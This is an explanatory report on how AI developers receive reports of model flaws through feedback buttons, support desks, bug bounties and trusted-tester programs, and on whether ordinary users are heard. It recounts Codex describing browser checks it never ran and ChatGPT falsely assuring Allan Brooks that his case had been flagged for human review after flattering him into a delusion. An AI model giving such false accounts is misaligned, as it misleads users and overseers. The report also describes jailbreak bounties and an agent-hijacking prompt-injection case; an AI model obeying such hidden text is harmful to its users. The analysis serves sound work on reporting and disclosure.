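# Unequal Access to AI Developers' Incident Channels: How Reports from Powerful and Ordinary Users Are Received

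## How a report of strange model behavior reaches a developer

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each model before release and learn about more faults afterwards, partly from users. Someone using a chatbot on a phone can press a thumbs-down button or write to a support desk. A security researcher may be invited to a program that pays for reports of faults, and a government laboratory may have a signed agreement and a contact inside the company. These routes differ in who can use them, who reads the reports and how the company responds. Researchers and developers disagree about whether treating reports differently is a sensible use of limited attention or keeps companies from hearing about problems that only the general public runs into.

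### Flaws, incidents and anomalies

The terms for reporting problems come from several fields and overlap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, defines four of them. A *flaw*, the broadest term, is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An *incident* is an event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* have the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers tend to say *hazard*, while security professionals say *vulnerability* when discussing threats to software.

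An *anomaly* is model behavior that the user did not expect and that may or may not prove to be a flaw. Suppose a chatbot recommends double the normal dose of a painkiller. A user who is surprised by this has seen an anomaly. If the model gives such advice repeatedly, against its developer's policy, it has a flaw, which a safety engineer would call a hazard. If somebody takes the dose and falls ill, there has been an incident. The user can only report the anomaly, because establishing a flaw takes repeated trials and knowledge of how the system should behave, and the developer is usually much better placed to supply both.

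### Why a crash is easier to report

When ordinary software crashes, it usually prints an error message. The user can paste the message into a report, and two strangers with the same message can tell that they have the same problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied public bug reports for AI agents, which are models connected to software that carries out their actions. The report with the most engagement in their collection, with 124 thumbs-up reactions and 81 comments, concerned a crash with a distinctive message. Another crash report became the main thread for many duplicates.

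In spring 2026, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, returned to a session after a long break and found Claude forgetful and repetitive. It kept working, but less well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to a change of March 26, meant to discard old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the system discard it again at every later turn. Anthropic believes the same bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster than expected, so one fault produced two sets of complaints with no obvious connection. A user who reported only that "Claude seems worse today" would have been right, but the report would have been of little use to an engineer.

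The programmer also could not easily have proved the point by trying again. A language model picks each piece of its answer partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. Answers can still vary when that randomness is switched off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a different sum and eventually a different answer. The result can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the user cannot see. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, an accident of sampling, a condition of the environment or some mixture of these.

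### Six steps from surprise to fix

For a report to lead to a fix, a user has to notice the strange behavior, find a channel and file the report. Then a person has to read it, engineers have to make the behavior happen again (*reproduction*), and someone with authority has to act.

Many reports are never made. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The 79% figure overstates how much users overlook, because "failure" covers much more than flaws, including answers that merely missed the user's goal, and users who saw a mistake and left without complaining also count as silent. Conversations with only one user message also leave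 hardly any room for complaint, but among longer conversations the silent share was still 50%. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests, failures became much rarer but most were still invisible, as one might expect when the user sends only one message.

Chen and colleagues found something similar among people who did complain. They examined 255 bugs that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way. Of these, 108 were silent errors, where the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result, and 71 were crashes. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, described a series of browser checks it had never run, which the user could discover only by comparing its account with the permissions and the log. The true share of silent errors is presumably higher, because the sample contains only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and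 discussed.

Finding a channel is difficult even for specialists. Longpre and colleagues, who surveyed 12 reporting systems, found that many AI researchers did not know about the channels OpenAI and Anthropic offer. They also note that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Casual users would probably do no better. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people usually either email the developer and never hear what became of the report, or denounce the flaw on social media.

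Filing a report then takes effort. Reporters asked Longpre and colleagues for short forms, while recipients wanted detail. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, since the same model may be available through a website, a programming interface and another company's product. Many users will not know these details.

A developer may read a report and still not recognize the problem. Anthropic began investigating the Claude Code complaints in early March 2026 but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that performance had declined for weeks and that the company had been slow to respond to users' complaints. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open with users, pointing to the technical account it had published.

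Difficulty reproducing the problems caused further delay. Anthropic's internal use and tests did not show them at first, and two unrelated experiments hid the forgetfulness bug from its own staff. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Something similar had happened the year before, when three separate infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company on the "confusing mix of reports" that resulted. In its worst hour, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, so most people trying to confirm a complaint would have seen nothing wrong. Users began complaining in August. Anthropic announced the root causes on September 12 and the resolution on September 17, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

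Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. An angry public post may therefore attract plenty of attention without giving engineers the conversation they need. Anthropic credited the 2026 fixes to people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

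The last step requires a decision, and sometimes there is no technical fault to fix. In one of the changes behind the 2026 complaints, Anthropic deliberately reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default, to save time. It reversed the change on April 7, about a month later, after users said they preferred better answers. In other cases, people disagree about who is responsible for the problem. Chen and colleagues found that users proposed safeguards in the surrounding software, while developers blamed the model or responded slowly.

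### The arithmetic of the chain

Because a report must survive every step, the chance of a fix is a product:

P(fix) = P(notice) × P(find channel) × P(file) × P(read) × P(reproduce) × P(act)

Each term is the chance of completing that step given that all earlier steps succeeded. The illustrative figures below compare an ordinary user with a tester the developer has accepted, each of whom meets the same flaw once.

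| Step | Ordinary user | Accepted tester | Tester's advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User notices the behavior | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 times |
| User finds a channel | 0.2 | 1 | 5 times |
| User files a report | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 times |
| A person reads it | 0.05 | 1 | 20 times |
| Engineers reproduce it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 times |
| Someone with authority acts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| **Chance of a fix** | **about 1 in 4,400** | **about 40%** | **about 1,800 times** |

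Whether a person reads the report makes the largest single difference. If a person read every report from ordinary users and nothing else changed, those users' chance of success would rise to about 1 in 220. If everyone could also find the channel, it would rise to about 1 in 44. The rest of the gap between ordinary and powerful users comes from modest disadvantages that multiply.

If ordinary users' chances were independent, about 2,300 of them would have to encounter the fault before the chance of at least one successful report matched the single tester's 40%. A popular product easily has that many users if the fault affects everybody, but if it affects only 200 speakers of a small language, that chance is about 4%. Assuming independence can overstate the chance of success, since a fault that engineers cannot reproduce from one report may be just as hard to reproduce from a hundred. It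 can also understate it, because a cluster of similar complaints can attract attention that none of them would get alone.

### Channels and the status of the reporter

Developers receive reports through four kinds of channels. Feedback buttons, report forms and support desks take reports from users generally, though OpenAI asks people on its help page to try a list of fixes before contacting support. Bug bounties pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope, and the related vulnerability disclosure programs take reports of security flaws, usually without payment. Trusted-tester arrangements give selected people, large customers or outside evaluators early or deeper access to a model in return for feedback. Under agreements with developers, public bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test the most advanced models.

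An *open channel* is one that any user can enter without the developer's prior approval. A *gated channel* admits only people or organizations the developer has accepted. A single family of channels can include both kinds. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that Anthropic's model safety bounty is invitation-only, while other bounties take submissions from the public.

*Reporter status* is whatever gives a report weight apart from its content. It includes office, since a ministry or a chief executive is awkward to ignore, and money, since a large customer can take its business elsewhere. Experts get the benefit of the doubt, and reporters with contacts can message an employee instead of joining the queue. Reporters with an audience can embarrass the developer by making their complaint public. Language affects whether the reader can judge the report at all, and country affects which laws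 apply and how close the reporter is to the developer's professional circle.

An accepted tester's report may succeed because of its quality rather than the tester's status. A report with the exact version, the inputs and a count of how often the fault occurs deserves a quicker reading than "it's broken", whoever wrote it. Developers' responses to two reports with the same content but names of different status would show the effect of status more clearly. In practice, status and report quality are hard to separate because the access that comes with status also helps people write better reports.

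### Sound triage or hidden faults

One answer is that tiered channels are sound *triage*, a way of sorting reports to decide which ones staff will read, reproduce, pass on and fix. Its proponents argue that staff attention is scarce and most anomalies are probably not flaws. Recipients of reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need comprehensive information to sort reports well, and security researchers warned that submissions differing only in small details could flood a shared system. Ordinary users also see the value of detailed reports. On OpenAI's community forum, vb, in *The ChatGPT bug fixing sprint*, called for bugs that people could clearly reproduce, and a reply argued that exact steps help patterns to surface "instead of isolated complaints". On this view, priority goes to people whose reports are most likely to be usable, and a developer that gave every thumbs-down equal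 time would fix fewer flaws.

The opposing view is that tiered channels hide faults that only ordinary users encounter. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that the people who live with a system know of failures that developers cannot anticipate, and deserve a real way to report them. They consider social media a poor substitute because it favors faults that are funny or alarming and affect nearly everybody. They cite a Mozilla study of YouTube's recommendations in which non-English speakers fared worst, a pattern that a small group of English-speaking testers could easily miss. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, likewise expect developers without regular user reports to miss important flaws and fix others more slowly. But they focus mainly on independent researchers, who have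 more expertise than the average chatbot user, so their argument applies less directly to ordinary users.

The two camps partly agree. Dai and colleagues accept that one bad experience does not establish a problem with the system, and they do not ask developers to act on every complaint. They want someone to collect reports in a structured way, look for patterns and act on those they find. The camps therefore disagree largely about two factual questions: whether accepted testers run into the same faults as everyone else, and whether a developer can find the important patterns in an open channel at a reasonable cost.

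## Feedback buttons, report forms and support desks

Someone with no contacts at an AI company can tap the thumbs-down under an answer, fill in a report form or write to the support desk. Companies set up these routes mainly to improve their models, deal with forbidden content and fix account problems. A report that the model is behaving strangely does not quite match any of these purposes.

### What a thumbs-down sends

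In ChatGPT, the thumbs-down button leads to a list of issues, and OpenAI tells users who want to report a conversation to pick "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. OpenAI may then train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Claude's feedback button works in much the same way. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. The stored data doesn't include raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat.

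When users submit feedback through Gemini's button, Google collects the conversation along with personal content that Gemini took from connected apps, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. If users have turned off "Keep Activity", the setting that saves their chats, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context. A cautious user who reports one answer may therefore share a day of conversations.

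Mistral, a French AI company, tells users in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* that reporting content gives the company the right to access both their input and the model's output to improve its services. The right applies worldwide and lasts as long as the intellectual property rights do.

Some users have limited feedback options or none. Gemini works without an account, but giving feedback requires signing in. People with school accounts and some work accounts can rate an answer but cannot add a comment. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers business products, explains how owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch the buttons off for every member. OpenAI leaves feedback off in the Playground, its test page for programmers, until the account owner enables it. These settings protect confidential data, which schools and employers reasonably want,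 but they can leave a pupil or office worker unable to describe a fault in the tool where they saw it.

Google is the clearest about who reviews feedback, saying that specially trained teams do and that human review is necessary to identify and address problems. Its three-year storage limit applies to "reviewed feedback", which suggests that reviewers may not reach all feedback. OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that automated systems and a trained team review reports of problematic content, but these reports may not include every thumbs-down on a poor answer. Anthropic lists possible uses of feedback, including research and training, but does not promise that a person will read any particular item. On these pages, none of the three companies promises a reply to a thumbs-down.

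### Training data and incident reports

*Feedback + Control*, a design guide from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), distinguishes two uses for deliberate feedback. A team can read it for themes and change the product, or engineers can feed it directly into the model as a signal. The two uses require different things from the user.

A thumbs-down used for training is one of a great many labeled examples. The developer does not need to know who sent it, and a mistaken vote does little damage. An incident report describes a particular event, and a single report may justify action. An engineer may need to ask the reporter which version they were using or what happened next. Separating feedback from the user's account protects their privacy but makes it hard for the company to write back.

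A thumbs-down alone also doesn't show how serious a problem is. Users can tap it for a dull poem or for a response that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, and the two ratings look the same unless users add a reason. Google asks people to select "Offensive / Unsafe" where it applies, because the label helps its staff understand the rating.

Training on feedback can correct common faults without anyone reading the complaints, which is an advantage at this scale. It should work less well for rare faults, which get few votes, and for faults that users enjoy, since a user may well press thumbs-up while a chatbot is flattering them into a delusion.

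Feedback sent through a product can serve as an incident report if the developer treats it as one. Anthropic partly credited the feedback command in Claude Code for its 2026 repairs. OpenAI may also use support messages as training data to improve its models if the user has left training switched on.

### Who gives feedback

The developers do not state on their help pages how many people press these buttons or who those people are. Potts and Sudhof's count of silent failures is only a rough guide because it is based on what people typed, and someone who typed no complaint may still have tapped the thumbs-down.

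Google PAIR's guide lists several reasons people give feedback, including payment, reputation, altruism and the enjoyment of venting, each of which skews the sample. Altruistic users may contribute less when someone else has already made their point, and their number may vary between cultures. People who see no benefit may not bother, or may submit something meaningless. The guide draws on Google's own user research, much of it unpublished, and is better evidence of why people give feedback than of how many do.

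Privacy is another likely reason people don't report problems. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, o.auth worried that the presence of the buttons meant OpenAI was training on the conversation. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible after a person switches training off. The worry was partly mistaken, because pressing a button is what shares the conversation. But someone who had talked to ChatGPT about an illness, a debt or a divorce would have good reason not to press one. If many people make that choice, developers will hear least about faults in the most sensitive conversations.

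The guide advises designers to tell users what their feedback will change, rather than only thanking them. It adds that even a simple acknowledgment can build trust.

### OpenAI's report form

A form can collect details that a button leaves out. In *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for links to the material and, if the user thinks it is illegal, a detailed explanation and the law involved. It says reporters "should receive" confirmation of receipt. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to act without enough information, and says it will notify the content's owner if it acts over a breach of its policies.

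That last promise makes sense on a social network, where one person reports what another has posted. In a private chat, the model wrote the reported text, so there is no third person to warn or ban. *Transparency & content moderation* lists measures such as warnings, account restrictions and blocked search results, but does not mention changes to the model. The list is not exhaustive, and OpenAI does mention one fix to the system elsewhere. Its Model Quality team may review websites that users report and apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable ones.

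OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes how the company's reviewers handle user reports. They assess each report as an alleged content violation, sometimes under a different category from the one the user picked. If the content breaks neither the law nor OpenAI's terms, they close the report without further action. Many reports of flaws would presumably be closed this way, because a chatbot that has become forgetful or agrees with everything may not have produced any prohibited content.

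One test suggests that even reports of forbidden content may get no reply. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account as a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held conversations about self-harm and eating disorders. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through the form and monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, without identifying which report it meant.

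The test measured only replies, so OpenAI may have read and acted on the other 19 reports without answering them. Staff might also have treated 20 reports from one account on one day as a single complaint. But the reports came from an apparent child and concerned suicide, and the researchers picked the matching category each time, so few reports from ordinary users would seem to have a stronger claim to an answer.

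### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The systems' forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and the table shows eight of the systems. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run reporting programs for other organizations. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates repairs when a security flaw affects several companies, and CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency. MITRE ATLAS catalogs attacks on AI systems.

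| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI, report form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability program | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
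| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allow anonymity. That could matter to an employee who sees a fault in a system their own employer uses.

Of the four developer forms, only OpenAI's report form is for safety incidents, so it is the natural choice for most ordinary complaints. It is also the only one for which the survey records no arrangement for sharing reports with other organizations or disclosing them publicly. Although it is longer than OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, it covers only 8 kinds of information, the fewest of any system in the survey, compared with 19 for MITRE ATLAS. Security researchers therefore get forms that collect more useful information and have some arrangement for sharing or disclosing their reports.

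Working out which form applies takes effort. OpenAI has several routes that may cover the same category, while Google accepts reports of some attacks through its vulnerability program and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Some researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's routes, and others did not know which one applied to a given flaw. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from developers, universities, security bodies and similar organizations, but did not include ordinary users as a group.

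### A trial of Google's and xAI's routes

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe what happens when experts use the same open channels as everyone else. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They were looking for a way to report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

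The thumbs-down button in Google's product let users label an answer as unsafe or harmful, but those who tried it got no acknowledgment and no way to follow what happened next. The legal complaint form carried a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Both covered only a particular answer and left no room to explain the underlying method, which an engineer would need.

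Google argues that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave counter that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, that is not a reason to leave a report unacknowledged.

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and directs them to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and attached screenshots of dangerous answers. He received only an automated reply.

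This is one email to one company, and someone may have read it. But it had much of what proponents of triage ask for, including an expert author, evidence and an obviously serious subject, and Barton-Cooper still did not get an answer through an open channel. He and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts on the relevant teams, which most people do not have, to get attention for their findings.

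Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer may leave reports unanswered to protect itself legally, rather than because its staff are overworked. They cite legal scholars who warn that documenting a model's risks may create evidence for people who later sue the developer, so silence could be safer for the company. They show that this incentive exists, but not that it explains xAI's silence.

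They also write that researchers outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks that yield information about chemical or biological weapons, which seems too broad. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* links to a form for universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats, and invites people to report other safety issues by email, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them.

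### Who can reach a person at the support desk

Someone who does not know about a safety address will probably click "Get help". For Claude, what happens next depends on the user's plan. Anthropic's *How to get support* lists the following tiers:

- Free users get the help pages and Fin, an AI support bot. They can get further support for deleting an account, if they cannot do it themselves.
- Subscribers to the Pro and Max plans can go from Fin to Anthropic's support staff.
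- On Team plans, owners can reach the staff. Other members get Fin and must ask an owner to write for them.
- Enterprise customers choose who may contact the staff. Those on qualifying plans have priority options during a serious outage.

According to Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support*, since June 8, 2026, anyone an Enterprise customer has not designated as a support contact has received only AI support, and the customer can switch off human support altogether.

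Here the rules explicitly treat reporters differently by status, which mostly depends on what they pay. That is normal for customer service, and most support questions are probably about passwords and invoices. Free users can still email a safety complaint, and Anthropic has listed a monitored inbox for erroneous, biased or offensive answers. But users have to know to report a strange answer there, because the help menu leads to Fin, a support chatbot.

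Paying does not guarantee a quick answer from a person either. Vecchioni (2026), in *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond*, describes disputing usage charges in a detailed email on March 7. The support bot, Fin, replied within two minutes and recommended a refund process that did not cover those charges. Vecchioni asked for a human and was still waiting a month later. This is one customer's account of a billing problem, but a report of strange model behavior would go through the same menu.

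### Allan Brooks's complaint

The most fully documented failure of these routes began in May 2025, when ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, into a delusion that lasted nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later got Brooks's permission to analyze the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands.

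When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that the conversation "will be logged, reviewed, and taken seriously". Brooks was skeptical and asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that ChatGPT had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

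None of this had any basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Like Brooks, another distressed man relied on a channel that did not exist. Adler mentions that this man, who died in April 2025, believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT.

Falsely confirming that a report was submitted is worse than giving no confirmation, because a user who believes it was submitted has no reason to send another. Brooks, however, persisted and contacted OpenAI's support desk himself.

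He wrote to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", described the psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and warned that others might not escape in time. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he received a personal reply with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing its memories of their chats.

Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email. He repeated that he was reporting serious psychological harm and asked OpenAI to escalate his report to the Trust & Safety or legal team. OpenAI's second reply gave a general explanation of why chatbots make things up and encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any answer that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and OpenAI again did not engage with the details.

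By directing Brooks to the thumbs-down button, the support desk treated his incident report as training data. He had already provided what an investigator would want, including a description of the harm and the evidence, and the button would have collected less.

Adler had the correspondence and published images of the replies, so there is little doubt about what Brooks received. It is harder to establish whether anyone at OpenAI acted on his messages without telling him. Adler saw no sign of it, and told Fortune (2025) that support had not escalated the case to Trust & Safety. Brooks has since sued. His side's *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) goes further than Adler, alleging that his injuries were a foreseeable result of ChatGPT's behavior.

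The public also knows about Brooks because the *New York Times* profiled him and put him in touch with Adler. Other users may have sent similar messages and received similar replies without anyone outside OpenAI hearing about it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI executives were receiving emails from users about strange conversations in March 2025, before Brooks's ordeal, according to a *New York Times* investigation excerpted by MIT Media Lab in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company still did not realize how widespread the problem was. One reason, according to the investigation as republished by Khaleej Times, was that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

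In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it sometimes encountered users in serious distress. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* recounts that in October the company described its work to improve ChatGPT's answers to people showing signs of psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. The MIT lab found that a newer model performed significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

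These changes affect what ChatGPT does during a conversation and should mean that fewer people end up in Brooks's situation. Those who do will still need support staff to recognize what they are reporting. Adler also recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and testing whether they describe those features honestly, which would directly address the false escalation.

### Volume, cost and training

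Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI. The company receives an enormous number of questions, answering them all carefully would be very expensive, and many of its support staff are not equipped to deal with people in crisis. Someone who spends the day explaining account settings may see a message about ChatGPT's personality and memory and send the standard answer on those topics. Developers also receive baseless reports, and Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

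ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in a thousand wrote to OpenAI each week, and a member of staff spent ten minutes on each message, OpenAI would need about 3,300 people working 40-hour weeks to handle the messages.

Handling only the serious cases would take far fewer people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Platformer converts to 560,000 people. If one in a hundred of them wrote in, and someone with suitable training spent half an hour on each message, about 70 people could handle them. Both response rates are invented, but the two staffing totals would still be far apart if the rates changed fairly substantially. OpenAI could surely afford 70 specialists. It would be harder to pick out those 5,600 messages from the other 794,400. The support desk failed to do this three times in Brooks's case,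 even though he had told it exactly what kind of message he was sending.

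## Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure programs

Unlike a support desk, which has to deal with whatever people send it, a bug bounty accepts only the kinds of fault on a published list. AI companies adopted bug bounties from software security, where they work well for faults such as a database that leaks customers' records. The companies' public bounties still mostly cover faults like these. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their large rewards for jailbreaks in private programs that researchers must apply to join.

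### From application to fix

Suppose a microbiologist finds a single prompt that gets ChatGPT past its refusals on dangerous biology. The natural place to report it is OpenAI's Bio Bounty, which changed from a temporary campaign to an ongoing private program in July (OpenAI, 2026). To apply, the microbiologist needs a ChatGPT account and a short application giving their name, affiliation and experience.

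OpenAI decides which applicants to admit. For the spring round, OpenAI promised in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) to invite "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", meaning people with a record of attacking systems to find their weaknesses. It also reviewed new applications, but newcomers were joining a program that already had regular participants.

Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before OpenAI admits them to the platform where participants submit their work. In the spring round, the NDA covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

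The spring rules required a single prompt to get successful answers to all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without setting off moderation. The first person to do this would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial wins at its discretion. In July it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. OpenAI grades the submissions itself, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that participants cannot see the rubric.

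The published terms give no deadline for a fix. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, finds that developers listen but dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetable and do not guarantee that they will act. Some evidence suggests that private bounties lead to repairs, but it comes from a developer. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its bounty and other testing had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had effective remedies for all of them.

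Anthropic's private bounty works similarly. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000, began with the previous year's participants and invited applications from experienced red-teamers and others with demonstrated expertise (Anthropic, 2025). It kept the program invitation-only so it could give timely feedback on submissions.

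### What the programs accept

The public bounties are easier to enter but have stricter requirements for reports. On its HackerOne page, Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and steps that its staff can reproduce. It promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days and to make its best efforts to keep the reporter informed. If several people report the same fault, only the first reproducible report earns a reward. Anthropic has also closed its separate unpaid disclosure program and now directs those reports to the bounty.

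This bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes much the same issues but gives a different email address, so even a careful reader could be unsure where to report them.

OpenAI has gone further towards accepting reports of faults in how its products behave. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents. For example, it covers hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak their data, if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Staff can move a report between the safety and security bounties,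 so the reporter doesn't have to pick the right one.

Longpre and colleagues found that Google's AI bounty accepts three of Google's four categories of prompt attack. Meta and SpaceXAI both exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Program | Who may report | What it accepts | Where other bad answers go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Other OpenAI channels |
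| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Agent hijacking, leaks, evasion of account controls | Considered case by case if they directly harm users |
| Anthropic private bounty | Invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks on CBRN weapons | Email |
| Anthropic security bounty | The public, with exceptions for sanctions | Faults in infrastructure and code | Email |
| Google AI bounty | The public | Security faults and three kinds of prompt attack | Separate content channels |

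Google leaves jailbreaks out because it considers them slow to fix. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, its program page similarly said that model safety issues fit badly because they are "not individual, discrete bugs" (quoted by TechTarget). Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium defended the exclusion to SiliconANGLE (2023), arguing that a limited scope helps a company follow up on every bug and that it may still be working on the excluded problems internally.

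This argument has some merit. An engineer can repair a faulty permission check and test the repair the same afternoon, whereas making a model flatter people less may require retraining, with side effects elsewhere. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, since Anthropic's 2025 remedies support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that fixes need not take so long.

### Would a disturbing conversation qualify?

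Allan Brooks's month of delusion with ChatGPT is a good test of whether these programs cover harm to ordinary users, because the harm was serious and he had kept the transcripts. Anthropic's security bounty would exclude a similar case today under its rule against reports about model content. Google would treat it as a content problem and send it elsewhere. The private jailbreak bounties would not cover it either, since Brooks was not trying to get past any safeguard.

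OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which did not exist when Brooks complained in 2025, comes closest to covering a complaint like his. None of its listed categories includes a chatbot that reinforces a delusion, but OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" if there are also "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Brooks could easily have shown a direct path to harm, but proposing such steps is much harder for a layman. Adler, who unlike Brooks had worked on safety at OpenAI, suggested giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features. That might count as a discrete remedy for ChatGPT's false promise to escalate the case, but nobody has a similarly specific remedy for the delusion.

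Some faults that ordinary users encounter would be in scope. A person who opens their chat history and sees a stranger's conversation has probably found a security flaw. Their report might still not qualify, because Anthropic's bounty requires a working proof of concept and the stranger's conversation may be gone when they refresh the page.

That leaves most people with email. Anyone can write to the address Anthropic gives users for safety issues, but the bounty's promise of an acknowledgment within three days doesn't apply there.

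### Secrecy and unseen rubrics

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have three main complaints about the private bounties. Researchers can take part only if the developer accepts them, they must keep their findings secret indefinitely, and the developer grades the findings against a rubric they cannot read.

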